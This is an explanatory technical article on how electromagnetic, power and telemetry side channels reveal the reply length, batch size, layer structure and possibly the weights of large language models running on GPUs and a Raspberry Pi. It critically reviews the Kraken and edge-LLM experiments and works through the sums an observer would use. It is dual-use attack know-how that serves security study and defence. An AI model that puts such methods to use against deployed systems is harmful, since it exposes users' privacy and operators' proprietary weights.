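# What electromagnetic and power measurements reveal about a running large language model

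## How language models generate text and why hardware leaks information about it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The computation runs on a processor, usually a graphics card (GPU) in a data centre but sometimes the small chip of a single-board computer. A working processor draws a varying current and gives off radio-frequency signals, called its electromagnetic (EM) emission. Security researchers call these by-products side channels, meaning physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something its designers did not mean to disclose. A recording of such an effect over time, such as the power draw during one reply, is called a trace.

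The study of power traces began with cryptographic chips. Kocher (1998) announced three related attacks in *Differential Power Analysis*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list. A later paper of the same title, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, examined ways to find secret keys in tamper-resistant devices from their power consumption. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, credit Lejla Batina and colleagues with introducing in 2019 the method for extracting neural network weights.

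### From prompt to reply

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that researchers have used in several side-channel experiments, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are published, and the "1B" in its name means it has roughly a billion of them.

A forward pass is one run of the calculation through the whole network. It starts by looking up each token in a table to turn it into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 of these layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one, and further matrix multiplications transform the result. The output of the last layer is rescaled to give the hidden state,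 which in this model is 2,048 numbers that represent the text so far.

The output layer, also called the LM head, multiplies the hidden state h by a single matrix, z = W·h, where W has one row for every token in the vocabulary and z is the resulting list of scores. For Llama 3.2 1B, this takes 128,256 × 2,048, or about 263 million, multiplications to choose one token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them.

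Generation has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt at once and produces the first output token. It also stores intermediate results for the prompt's tokens in the key-value cache so that later passes do not have to recompute them. Each later forward pass is a decode step, which takes in the newest token, reads the cache and, in ordinary generation, adds one token to the reply. A five-token reply therefore takes one prefill and four decode steps.

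The procedure is very regular. Each pass runs through sixteen similar layers in sequence, and similar passes repeat until the reply ends. In a model of this design, every decode step also runs the same operations whichever word it produces.

### Four things an observer might learn

Architectural hyperparameters are the design choices that set a model's shape, such as the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. They are the same for every user and every reply. A proprietary model's hyperparameters may be a trade secret, but those of a model with published weights are already public, so an observer who recovers them from a trace learns at most which model is running.

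Whoever operates a model chooses its run-time settings and can change them without changing the model itself. One setting is the batch size, the number of sequences that the hardware processes together. Another is numerical precision, the number of bits that store each weight or intermediate value. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on a graphics card in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran the instruction-tuned version of the same model on a Raspberry Pi in a compressed, mostly 4-bit format. The two devices did different work to run the same architecture.

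The number of tokens is a property of a single exchange: how long the prompt was, or how long the reply.

Content is the most sensitive of the four and the hardest to get. It covers the identity of the tokens in a prompt or reply, which affects the user's privacy, and the values of the weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

Architecture, run-time settings and token counts change which operations the hardware performs, how many it performs, or how long they take, whereas content changes only the numbers that pass through those operations. Cryptographers have long treated identifying the operations and recovering the data as separate problems. Standaert's *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks* shows the power trace of a smart card running the AES cipher, in which a pattern repeats ten times, once for each round of the cipher. The pattern doesn't reveal the key, because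 the number of rounds is public, but it helps an attacker find the part of the trace to study. The layers of a language model can help an attacker in the same way.

Standaert also describes a case where the sequence of operations reveals the secret. Some encryption software raises numbers to a secret power by squaring at every step and multiplying only when the current bit of the secret is 1. If squaring and multiplying look different in the trace, an attacker can read the secret directly from it. The closest equivalent in text generation is the length of the reply, because the number of decode steps depends on what the model wrote.

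### Why a working chip leaks

Digital circuits consist of transistors that act as switches. In CMOS, the usual circuit technology, a logic gate that goes from 0 to 1 has to charge a small capacitance, and the charge comes from the power supply. Standaert gives the resulting power as

P = C · V² · p · f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and p the probability that the gate goes from 0 to 1 in a given cycle. The work that the chip is doing enters through p. (Power management can also change V and f with the load, which adds a slower variation of its own.)

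The same current also produces EM emission. By the Biot–Savart law, the magnetic field from a short piece of wire is proportional to the current in it and falls with the square of the distance. A real chip has far too many conductors for the law to predict its radiation exactly, but the law explains why the field varies with the current and why the field's orientation depends on the direction of the current, which a power reading doesn't show.

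A processor's power consumption depends most obviously on the operation it is performing. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) point out in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that a processor uses different circuits to add two numbers and to load a register, and that the two consume different amounts of power. The data also matter because they determine how many transistors switch inside the active circuit. For example, adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00.

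A measurement from the same paper shows how faint the data effect is. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card's power draw during 4,000 encryptions and examined the instant when the card computed a certain intermediate value. The readings at that instant averaged 120 on the instrument's scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10.66. The researchers then split the readings by one bit of the intermediate value. The mean was 116.9 where the bit was 1 and 121.9 where it was 0. This gap is about half a standard deviation, so the two distributions overlap heavily and a single reading is not enough to determine the bit. Averaging many readings can show whether the two groups differ, because it reduces random variation but preserves a consistent difference.

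A graphics card makes this harder. It executes threads in groups of 32, with many groups active at once, and everything other than the value of interest acts as noise. Kocher and colleagues maintain that enough traces will reveal even a single transistor's contribution. That helps far more with recovering the weights, which stay fixed and are used in every pass, than with recovering a particular reply, which the machine may generate only once.

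### Where the observer measures

The closest place to measure is on the chip. A small magnetic loop, held against the processor or the circuit board beneath it, picks up the near field, the region close to an emitting source. Aiming the loop at one part of the chip keeps out much of the unrelated activity. The observer needs possession of the device, or at least a few undisturbed minutes beside it with the case open. Placing the loop is easy on a Raspberry Pi, but on a large graphics card the cooling assembly covers the chip. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the assembly for a probe risks overheating the card and shutting it down.

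An antenna works at a distance, in the far field, where the signal travels as a wave. It must be near enough to receive a weak signal, but the observer doesn't have to touch the device or open its case. Horvath and colleagues model the received signal as a radio broadcast in which the chip's clock is the carrier wave and the computation varies its amplitude. A software-defined radio, which does most of its signal processing in software, can tune to the clock frequency and keep only that variation, so the observer does not need an oscilloscope fast enough to record the carrier. However, signals from everything that radiates in that narrow band arrive mixed together.

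The border between the two regions is only approximate. A common formula places it at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues get about 1 cm for a GPU die 2.5 cm across and a clock of 2,565 MHz, but they add that the radiation may not come from the die. If the source were 30 cm long, roughly the length of a large graphics card, the border would be at 1.5 m.

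A meter on the supply line measures the current directly. The classic setup is a small resistor in series with the chip's power input and an oscilloscope that records the voltage across it. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, suggest 10 ohms for a smart card that draws up to 110 milliamperes and 0.3 ohms for a programmable chip that draws around an ampere, since a larger resistor would leave the chip with too little voltage. Someone has to open the supply circuit to fit the resistor. A meter further upstream, at the wall socket or in the rack, is easier to install, but it measures the whole machine, and the power supply smooths out fast changes before they reach the meter.

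Telemetry needs no separate instrument, because processors contain sensors for power, temperature and similar quantities and report the readings to software so that operators can manage load and cooling. An observer needs permission to run a program on the machine, or access to the system that collects the readings, and can work remotely. Telemetry is slow, however. Goodwill and colleagues, writing about tests on cryptographic software, ask for an instrument that can follow changes at half the chip's clock rate or faster. A sensor that reports ten times a second provides one reading for every 150 million cycles of a 1,500 MHz processor. That may be enough to tell a busy machine from an idle one, but not to distinguish individual multiplications.

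### Profiling, and the test for leakage

To infer something about a computation from a trace, an observer needs to know what traces each possible computation produces, and can learn this by profiling. The observer runs known computations on a reference device of the same kind as the target, records and labels the traces, and fits a statistical model to them. The model then classifies unlabelled traces from the target. In the template attack, an older form of profiling that Standaert describes, the model is a normal distribution for each candidate value, estimated from a few hundred to a few thousand traces. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a neural network instead.

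Profiling a cryptographic chip can require an identical device whose keys the attacker can change, and such a device may be hard to get. This is much less of an obstacle for a language model with published weights, because anyone can buy the same board, download the same model and have it generate any words needed for the profile.

Instead of profiling a device, an attacker can assume a general rule for how its power use depends on the data it processes. A common assumption is that power rises with the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. For each guess at a secret number, the attacker computes the power variation that the guess implies, then checks which guess's prediction best correlates with the measurements.

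Before attempting any of this, researchers usually test whether the traces depend on the data at all. The standard procedure is the one that Goodwill and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2011. The tester records one group of traces while the device processes the same fixed input over and over, and another while it processes random inputs, alternating between the two so that a slow drift in temperature cannot pass for a difference. At every instant of the trace the tester then computes Welch's t, a statistic for comparing two averages:

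t = (mean A − mean B) / √(s²A/nA + s²B/nB)

Here s is the standard deviation of each group at that instant, and n is the number of traces in it. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage.

If the 4,000 traces in the smart-card measurement split evenly between the two values of the bit, the absolute value of t is about 15.5. About 170 traces in each group would have been enough to reach 4.5.

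The threshold implies a false-alarm chance of about 0.00001 for each instant tested, according to Whitnall and Oswald's *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. A trace can contain ten million instants, so a device that leaked nothing would still cross the threshold at around a hundred of them. Goodwill and colleagues therefore require two independent sets of traces, and count a crossing only if it occurs at the same instant and in the same direction in both.

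A crossing shows that the two groups of traces differ statistically, but not that anyone can recover a secret. Goodwill and colleagues designed the test so that laboratories could fail a device without having to extract its key. Nearly every intermediate value differs between the fixed-input and random-input groups, so the test does not show which value is responsible or whether a trace could single out one token among 128,256. Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, warns that leakage found by such a test is not always exploitable. For a given difference, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, and Whitnall and Oswald note that a large enough sample will always turn up arbitrarily small differences. A result below 4.5 does not prove that a device is safe, since the tester may have collected too few traces or looked for the wrong kind of dependence.

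## What a trace can reveal in principle

A reply's length is easier to recover from a trace than its words are, because each additional token adds a whole forward pass to the trace.

### The number of tokens in one reply

Suppose a machine answers one request at a time and every decode step takes equally long. The number of generated tokens is then

n = 1 + (total time − prefill time) / decode-step time

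The prefill produces the first output token, and each decode step produces one more. In an invented example, a machine works for 1,095 ms, spending the first 120 ms on the prefill and 25 ms on each decode step. The remaining 975 ms hold 39 steps, so the reply has 40 tokens.

Engineers use the same sum in reverse to predict how long a server will take to handle a request. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) adds the prefill time, the decode time and a fixed overhead for scheduling and similar work. An observer who times the whole request must also subtract this overhead. In the example, an observer who missed 25 ms of overhead would count one token too many.

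Measurements support the division. *Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (2026) reports tests in which Llama 3.1 8B received a 10,000-token prompt and generated between 512 and 8,192 tokens. Prefill time was constant, and decode time rose linearly with output length. However, the slope differed greatly between the software frameworks tested, one of which generated only about 8 tokens a second. The observer therefore needs the step time for the particular combination of model, hardware and software.

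An error in the step time matters more the longer the reply is. If the observer assumes 25.25 ms instead of 25 ms, an error of 1%, the estimate in the example becomes 39.6 tokens, which still rounds to 40. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the same error puts the estimate off by about 10 tokens. To get the exact number at that length, the observer would have to know the step time to within 0.05%, or about 12 microseconds. An error of 25 ms in the prefill time, by contrast, changes the estimate by one token, however long the reply is.

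Counting the steps one by one avoids the growing error, because the observer only has to recognise each step, whether it lasts 25 ms or 27 ms. A missed step still lowers the count by one token, and unrelated activity that resembles a step raises it by one.

The duration of the prefill also gives some indication of the prompt's length. Recasens and colleagues calculate this duration from the number of arithmetic operations. Part of that number is proportional to the prompt's length, and another part, from attention, is proportional to the square of the length. By their count, the two parts are equal at about 15,000 tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, so doubling the length of a much shorter prompt roughly doubles the prefill time. Many servers store and reuse the results for prompt beginnings that recur, such as a standard set of instructions. The prefill time then reflects only the new part of the prompt.

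Prompt length can also leak without electromagnetic or power measurements. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) estimated the number of prompt tokens with an average error of 4.6. Their program ran on the same Nvidia chip as the language model and timed delays in moving memory pages between the processor and the graphics unit.

### What the layers reveal

If the boundaries between layers are visible within a decode step, the observer can count the layers just as they count tokens. The count doesn't depend on clock speed or numerical precision, so the number of layers is the easiest architectural hyperparameter to establish.

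The duration of a layer is harder to interpret because, when a fast chip generates a single reply, it spends most of the time fetching weights from memory. It uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per step. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that with 16-bit weights, a decode step on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics card, needs about one arithmetic operation for each byte it reads, whereas the card could perform about 295 in that time. Recasens and colleagues measured a similar imbalance on H100 cards running Mistral-7B with batches of requests. Memory reads used close to 80% of the available bandwidth on average, while the units that multiply matrices were active less than 30% of the time.

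The duration of a block is therefore roughly the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth:

duration = number of weights × bits per weight / (8 × bandwidth)

One measured duration can't separate the number of weights, their precision and the memory bandwidth. If a layer keeps its proportions, its number of weights grows with the square of its width, so a layer that is 2,048 numbers wide and stored at 16 bits takes as long as one that is 4,096 wide and stored at 4 bits. A lower clock speed can also lengthen the block, which looks the same as additional weights. An observer who has profiled an identical device knows its bandwidth, and one who knows the software may be able to guess the precision. With both, the observer can calculate the number of weights in the layer from the duration. Calculating the width also requires assuming the layer's proportions.

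### The case of Llama 3.2 1B

The published dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B make it possible to check how much these durations would reveal. The configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives a width of 2,048 for the model and 8,192 for the feed-forward part, the matrix multiplications that follow attention. The model's 32 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Each layer therefore has about 61 million weights, with about 10.5 million for attention and 50.3 million for the feed-forward part. The output layer has about 263 million.

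At equal precision, the output layer takes 4.3 times as long as one of the 16 layers. This ratio is more useful than either duration alone because the bandwidth cancels out, provided the chip reads both layers at the same rate. The ratio differs between models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the dimensions of many open models, and the following figures come from multiplying those dimensions.

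| Model | Layers | Weights per layer | Weights in output layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 61 million | 263 million | 4.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 67 million | 206 million | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 101 million | 394 million | 3.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 78 million | 263 million | 3.4 |

Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo-2-1B have the same number of layers but different ratios. SmolLM3-3B has the same size output layer as Llama 3.2 1B but more than twice as many layers. An observer who knows that the target runs one of these four models could tell which one from the layer count and the ratio.

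Precision cancels out of the ratio only if it is the same for both blocks, and compressed models often mix precisions. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes this for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, whose newer formats give more bits to the output layer and attention and fewer to the feed-forward part. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists averages for another model, Llama 2 7B, of 4.84 bits per weight in the Q4_K_M format and 6.56 in Q6_K. If the layers of Llama 3.2 1B averaged 4.84 bits and its output layer used 6.56, the ratio of the durations would be about 5.9. An observer who knew the size of a layer but assumed equal precision would then estimate the vocabulary at about 174,000 tokens instead of 128,256.

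An observer can calculate bandwidth from a measured duration. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Alhalawani and colleagues timed the output layer at about 22.5 ms. They stored the layer in the Q6_K format, which uses 6.5625 bits per weight according to *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (2025). Six of those bits hold the weight itself, and the rest hold scale factors that groups of weights share. The layer's 263 million weights therefore occupy about 215 megabytes, and reading them in 22.5 ms requires about 9.6 GB/s.

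This is the effective rate of the processor and memory together, and it may be below the memory's limit. Alhalawani and colleagues held the processor at 1,500 MHz, which they say gave them more samples in the window. A slower processor wouldn't have lengthened the window if memory alone determined the speed, so the figure applies to this board at this clock speed.

The calculation also works backwards. An observer who knows the rate of 9.6 GB/s and the precision of 6.56 bits can convert 22.5 ms into 263 million weights, which is the product of the vocabulary size and the width. A model with a vocabulary of 64,128 and a width of 4,096 would give the same result.

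The duration of an ordinary layer can help separate the width from the vocabulary size, but only if the observer assumes how the layer's weight count relates to its width. A layer of Llama 3.2 1B has about 14.5 × width² weights. At equal precision, the ratio of 4.3 is therefore the vocabulary divided by 14.5 times the width, and an observer who also has the product of width and vocabulary can solve for both. The multiplier depends on the design, though, and is about 18.6 for SmolLM3-3B. Using 18.6 for the Llama model would give a width of about 1,810 and a vocabulary of about 145,000, each off by 12 or 13%. Model designers tend to choose round widths, so the observer might still guess 2,048. These measurements are much better suited to picking a model from a list of known ones than to determining the dimensions of an unknown one.

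### Steps that change length

Decode steps get longer as the text does, although the token formula assumes that they all last equally long. Each step also reads the key-value cache, which grows by one entry per sequence with every token. *RDKV* (2026) reports that a decode step of Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia A100 card took 26 ms at a context of 8,000 tokens and 82 ms at 128,000, an average increase of slightly less than half a microsecond per token of context.

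Even this small increase affects the count. If the model starts at a context of 8,000 tokens and generates 1,000 more, the last step is about half a millisecond longer than the first. An observer who divides the total decode time by the length of the first step will count about nine tokens too many. Someone who knows the increase per step, g, can correct for it, since m steps that start at a length of d take

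m × d + g × m × (m − 1) / 2

in total, and the observer can solve this for m. Recasens and colleagues use an expression of the same form for the cache reads, which in their model grow linearly with the length of the prompt and quadratically with the length of the reply.

The correction hardly matters for short texts. Singh calculates that a single sequence in Llama 3 8B would have to reach about 122,500 tokens before a step read as many bytes from the cache as from the weights. Some software also limits the cache's growth. RDKV compresses the cache to a fixed size, and steps then stayed at about 18 ms regardless of context length, so the simple formula would work again.

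In principle, the growth in step time as the cache fills also reveals information about the architecture. Each token adds 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size numbers to the cache, which is 131,072 bytes for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. But the A100 measurements show that a single bandwidth is only a rough approximation. If all the numbers were 16-bit, the card read the additional cache entries at about 290 GB/s, but must have read the weights at more than 600 GB/s to finish a step in 26 ms. An observer who used the rate for the weights would overestimate the size of a cache entry by a factor of two or more.

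Steps can also take more or less time for reasons that have little to do with the amount of data. *Non-Monotonic Latency in Apple MPS Decoding* (2026) reports on GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model, running on Apple's graphics hardware. Generation took 5.1 seconds with a limit of 384 tokens, 83.2 seconds with a limit of 512, and 8.8 seconds with a limit of 640. An observer relying on the step time from the 384-token run would estimate that the 83.2-second run produced more than 6,000 tokens. The anomaly remained with the key-value cache switched off, so a growing cache can't be the whole explanation. Counting individual steps would still give the right number of tokens, as long as the slow steps remained recognisable.

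### Several requests at once

Servers usually process requests in batches, where each decode step adds one token to every reply in the batch. If the observer counts 39 steps and the batch has eight replies, the machine has produced 312 tokens.

The requests in a batch rarely end together. With static batching, the server waits for the longest reply to finish before it starts a new batch, so an observer who counts the steps learns the length of that reply but only an upper limit for the others. Recasens and colleagues describe the more modern method, continuous batching, in which the server removes finished requests and admits new ones between steps. The decode steps can then continue for hours without a break. Even a perfect count doesn't show how many steps a particular user's request took, unless the observer can tell when that request entered and left the batch.

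An observer can't reliably infer the batch size from the length of a step. The server reads the weights once per step for the entire batch and the cache separately for each sequence, so memory traffic grows with the total number of tokens in all the sequences, which Recasens and colleagues call the active context. Eight requests with 1,000 tokens each cause the same traffic as one request with 8,000. The length of a step also doesn't reveal how the tokens are split between prompts and replies. When Recasens and colleagues ran batches of four on Mistral-7B, the attention calculation in the last step used 53.2% of the memory bandwidth with 2,048-token prompts and 256-token replies, and 52.8% with the two lengths swapped.

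The steps do lengthen faster with the eight short requests than with the single long one, because the eight add eight entries to the cache per step instead of one. At the A100's rate of growth this is only about 4 microseconds per step, so the observer would need a long run of steps during which no request joined or left. Power draw might provide another clue, since a larger batch means more arithmetic for every weight the chip reads. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of the energy that language models use, reports that most of the graphics cards tested went from less than half to nearly full utilisation between batch sizes of 32 and 256. Above 256 the power draw stayed roughly constant, so an observer could no longer use it to tell batch sizes apart.

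Batching also makes the steps less regular. Singh calculates that at a batch size of 128, the cache traffic of Llama 3 8B overtakes the weight traffic at only 957 tokens per sequence. The step length on a busy server can therefore change noticeably whenever long requests start or finish.

### Speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts models

Speculative decoding removes the fixed relation between forward passes and tokens. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Recasens and colleagues mention it among techniques that do more computation per memory read, but did not measure it.

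In the usual scheme, a pass that checks four drafted tokens adds between one and five tokens to the reply. If the observer counts 39 such passes after the prefill, the reply may have anything from 40 to 196 tokens, including the one the prefill produces. The small model's passes might also appear in the trace and reveal how many tokens it drafted, but not how many the large model accepted. An observer who has profiled the system on similar text could estimate the average number of tokens added per pass and multiply it by the number of passes to approximate the reply's length.

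A mixture-of-experts model can look smaller in a trace than it is. Its layers contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* lists one such model with 30.5 billion weights that uses only 3.4 billion per token, because each layer selects 8 of its 128 experts. For a single reply, the bytes moved in a decode step would suggest a conventional model about a ninth of the actual size. Similarly, Niu and colleagues found that Mixtral 8×7B, which uses two experts per token, needed about as much energy per token as a conventional model with 8 billion weights.

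With batching, the model's apparent size changes with the load because different tokens select different experts. If each token chose its 8 of 128 experts at random, a batch of 16 would use about 64% of the experts in a layer and a batch of 32 about 87%. The same model would seem much larger on a busy server than on an idle one. An observer could still count the layers and decode steps.

In these models, unlike in Llama 3.2 1B, the text affects which weights the chip reads, because the choice of experts depends on the text. If all the experts in a layer are the same size, how long a step takes for a single reply wouldn't reveal which experts were chosen.

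### Instruments slower than a decode step

To separate steps of 25 ms, an instrument has to take more than two readings per step, or more than 80 a second, and in practice it needs several times as many. A sensor that reports ten times a second gives one reading for every four steps. It can still show when the machine starts and stops working, each to within 100 ms, or four tokens, however long the reply is. But the observer can't measure the step time from the trace and has to take it from a profile, which again adds an error of 10 tokens in 1,000 for every 1% the profile is off.

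Infrequent readings can also produce a false pattern. If the steps last 25.5 ms and the sensor takes a momentary reading every 100 ms, each reading falls at a slightly different point in a step. The readings then rise and fall with a period of about 1.3 seconds, and an observer could mistake each cycle for one long step. A sensor that averages over the whole interval would weaken this false pattern but also smooth out the real steps.

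Niu and colleagues could divide energy use between prefill and decode with ordinary telemetry because their own software recorded which phase was running at each reading. An outside observer has no such labels and must find the boundary between the phases from the readings alone.

Counting layers requires a much faster instrument. If the Raspberry Pi read the ordinary layers at the same 9.6 GB/s as the output layer, and their weights averaged 4.84 bits, each layer would last just under 4 ms, and counting them would require more than 500 readings a second. An H100 using its full memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s would read a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 218 million weights, in 0.13 ms at 16 bits per weight, so separating the layers would require more than 15,000 readings a second.

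## Counting tokens with an antenna near a graphics card

A radio receiver is fast enough to separate decode steps. Horvath and colleagues' receiver in *Kraken* took 4 million samples a second, so a 10 ms decode step would span 40,000 samples. They recorded the signal from a graphics card while it generated text with Llama 3.2 1B, and each forward pass was visible in the recording.

### The set-up

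Horvath and colleagues ran the model on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming computers, using the Python library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. They left the card unmodified and put an antenna nearby, connected to a software-defined radio. In one setup, they removed the computer's glass casing and placed the antenna 25 cm from the centre of the chip. In the other, the antenna was 100 cm away with glass in between. They expected the glass to weaken the signal, but glass does not block radio waves as metal shielding would.

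The researchers tuned the receiver to 2,565 MHz, the frequency the card's core clock rises to by default under load. With a bandwidth of 2 MHz, the receiver picked up only signals between 2,564 and 2,566 MHz.

Horvath and colleagues measured the signal at the core clock's frequency, although they found that the card radiates much more strongly at the frequency of its memory. They wanted to recover the model's weights, and they expected the signal from a clock close to the arithmetic circuits to carry more information about the data. Someone who only wants to count tokens might do better with the memory signal, since a decode step consists largely of reading weights from memory. The published plots may therefore understate how well an antenna can count tokens.

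### Why a narrow band is enough

A band of 2 MHz is less than a thousandth of the clock frequency, yet it holds far more detail than counting requires. In symbols, the modulated clock signal that Horvath and colleagues assume is

s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πft + φ)

where f is the clock frequency, φ is a constant phase and A(t) is the varying amplitude. When the amplitude of such a wave rises and falls at a certain rate, the wave gains two weaker components, one above f and one below it, each at a distance equal to that rate. Decode steps of 10 ms repeat 100 times a second, so their main components are only 100 Hz from the clock frequency. The abrupt start and end of each step add components at multiples of 100 Hz. A receiver that keeps everything within 1 MHz of the clock frequency captures the first 10,000 of these multiples, and can follow changes that take about a microsecond.

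The receiver can't follow individual clock cycles because about 640 of them pass between samples. This doesn't affect counting decode steps, which last for millions of cycles, but it makes recovering a weight much harder, since a single multiplication accounts for only a tiny part of each sample.

An earlier experiment also supports using a narrow band. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) recorded an older Nvidia card, the RTX 2080, while it ran neural networks for image recognition. They used the card's memory signal at 1,700 MHz, one eighth of the memory's data transfer rate. Memory accesses change the strength of this signal. By trial and error, they found that a 1.4 MHz band gave a clear trace and kept the features they needed to recognise layers.

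Liang and colleagues first had to correct for spread-spectrum clocking. Many devices deliberately vary their clock frequency slightly to avoid radiating too much at any one frequency, which helps them meet legal limits on interference. The variation spreads the useful signal over a wider band, so a narrow filter removes part of it. In a recording made 2 m from the computer, behind an office wall, filtering alone erased some of the marks of a layer. The marks reappeared when the researchers learned the pattern of the clock's variation from a card of the same type and reversed it before filtering. Recognising a whole decode step takes less detail than recognising the type of a layer, so an observer who only counts tokens might manage without this correction.

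The formula for s(t) doesn't fully explain how the RTX 4090's clock behaved. With a batch size of 32, the core clock stayed at 2,565 MHz during the forward pass. With a batch size of 128, the monitoring software showed 2,865 MHz, 300 MHz from the centre of the receiver's band. If the core clock were the carrier, the signal should have moved to the new frequency. But Horvath and colleagues still received it at 2,565 MHz, only slightly weaker, and found almost nothing at 2,865 MHz. They suggest that the clock jumps between the two frequencies. That would account for the signal at 2,565 MHz but not for its near absence at 2,865 MHz, so some other part of the card may have been producing the signal. An observer can count bursts without knowing their source, but the source matters for the claim that the antenna was in the far field.

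### One burst per forward pass

Horvath and colleagues had the model generate one token, then two, and so on up to five, at a batch size of 32, and plotted the received signal for each run. Each forward pass appears as a separate burst, so the number of bursts matches the number of tokens generated for each sequence.

The first burst always lasts longer than the later ones, as expected of the prefill. Horvath and colleagues suggest that caching partly explains this. One-off work by the software, such as reserving memory, could also lengthen the first pass. Alhalawani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they held a probe against a Raspberry Pi, where a five-token reply produced one long window and four shorter ones. The pattern appears on two very different processors and with two different measurement methods, as expected if it comes from the structure of text generation.

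The bursts give the length of each reply, not the batch's total output, which was 160 tokens in the longest run. The experiment avoided the main difficulty of continuous batching, because the researchers set the number of tokens in advance and all 32 sequences ran for the same number of passes.

In another series of plots, Horvath and colleagues kept the output at five tokens and varied the batch size. Larger batches took longer, but not in proportion to their size. They say the exact relation depends on the software and the card's resources. Part of the reason is that each time the card reads the weights, it uses them for the whole batch. The change in clock speed may also have contributed. If the card really ran at 2,865 MHz with the batch of 128, each clock cycle took about 10% less time than with the batch of 32, which would offset some of the time needed for the additional work.

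An observer could still use a curve that isn't a straight line by measuring the time per step at each batch size on the same card, model and software, then looking up the time observed on the target. This works poorly wherever the curve is nearly flat, because a small error in the measured time leads to a large error in the batch size. Longer sequences also make steps longer, so the observer would need to know roughly how long the sequences are. Horvath and colleagues show in their plots that batch size affects the timing, but they didn't try to estimate an unknown batch size from a trace, so their results don't establish that an observer could do so.

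### How reliable is the count?

The evidence for token counting is a set of plots that readers can inspect by eye. Horvath and colleagues report no error rate and did not test a program that counts the bursts automatically. They knew how many bursts to expect before they looked, and they ran no blind test in which one person chooses the length of each reply and another has to state it from the trace alone.

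Horvath and colleagues give the batch size but not the distance of the antenna, so we can't tell from the plots whether the bursts are visible at 100 cm through glass. They also don't say whether each plot shows a single recording or an average of several, which matters because an observer of a real conversation usually has only one recording.

The five runs contain 15 forward passes altogether. Recognising all 15 would be weak evidence of a low error rate, because a method that misses 18% of passes at random would still have a 5% chance of doing so. Counting the tokens in a long reply exactly requires a much lower error rate. A method that misses one pass in a thousand and makes no other errors would give the exact length of a five-token reply 99.5% of the time, but of a 1,000-token reply only about 37% of the time.

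For many purposes, an error of one or two tokens in a thousand wouldn't matter. The bursts probably continue after the fifth token, since each token requires another forward pass, but a longer recording is more likely to include interference from other devices, pauses in the software and changes in clock speed. If the bursts are separate because the card is briefly less busy while the software selects a token and prepares the next pass, software that shortens these gaps would make the bursts harder to tell apart. An observer could instead estimate the count by dividing the total time by the time per step, but the error would grow with the length of the reply. The experiment makes token counting plausible for an observer beside a single card, but it doesn't show how accurate the count would be.

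### Hyperparameters the antenna did not recover

The summary of *Kraken* describes an exploratory analysis of "hyperparameter and weight leakage from LLMs in far field". The evidence under this heading concerns the number of generated tokens and the batch size, neither of which is part of the model's architecture.

Horvath and colleagues describe a two-stage attack. The attacker first identifies the model's architecture from the radiated signals, then uses the same signals to extract weights. In their experiments, however, they assume that the attacker has already identified the architecture. In their scenario, a developer has adapted an open model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing all the existing ones.

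Assuming a known architecture is reasonable for studying weights, but it means the experiment doesn't test whether the architecture can be recovered. Horvath and colleagues show signals from the first two layers, but in those tests they knew the model and controlled its weights. The receiver was probably fast enough to count the layers of an unknown model. If a 10 ms step covers sixteen layers and an output layer that takes about four times as long as each of them, each of the sixteen lasts roughly 0.5 ms, or about 2,000 samples. However, the boundaries between layers may not stand out from the noise. Liang and colleagues recognised layers from a distance in image-recognition networks, but those networks contain visibly different types of layer, whereas a language model's layers are nearly identical.

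### Was the antenna in the far field?

Horvath and colleagues use the formula R = 2D²/λ to calculate that the far field begins about 1 cm from the chip, which would put both antenna positions well within the far field. But the formula is unsuitable for a source as small as the chip, and the signal may come from something other than the chip.

Hum, in *Near/Far Field Distances*, a university lecture note, derives the formula for a long wire antenna. Waves from the end of the wire travel slightly further to a receiver at its side than waves from the middle do. At a distance r, the difference is approximately

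(D/2)² / (2r)

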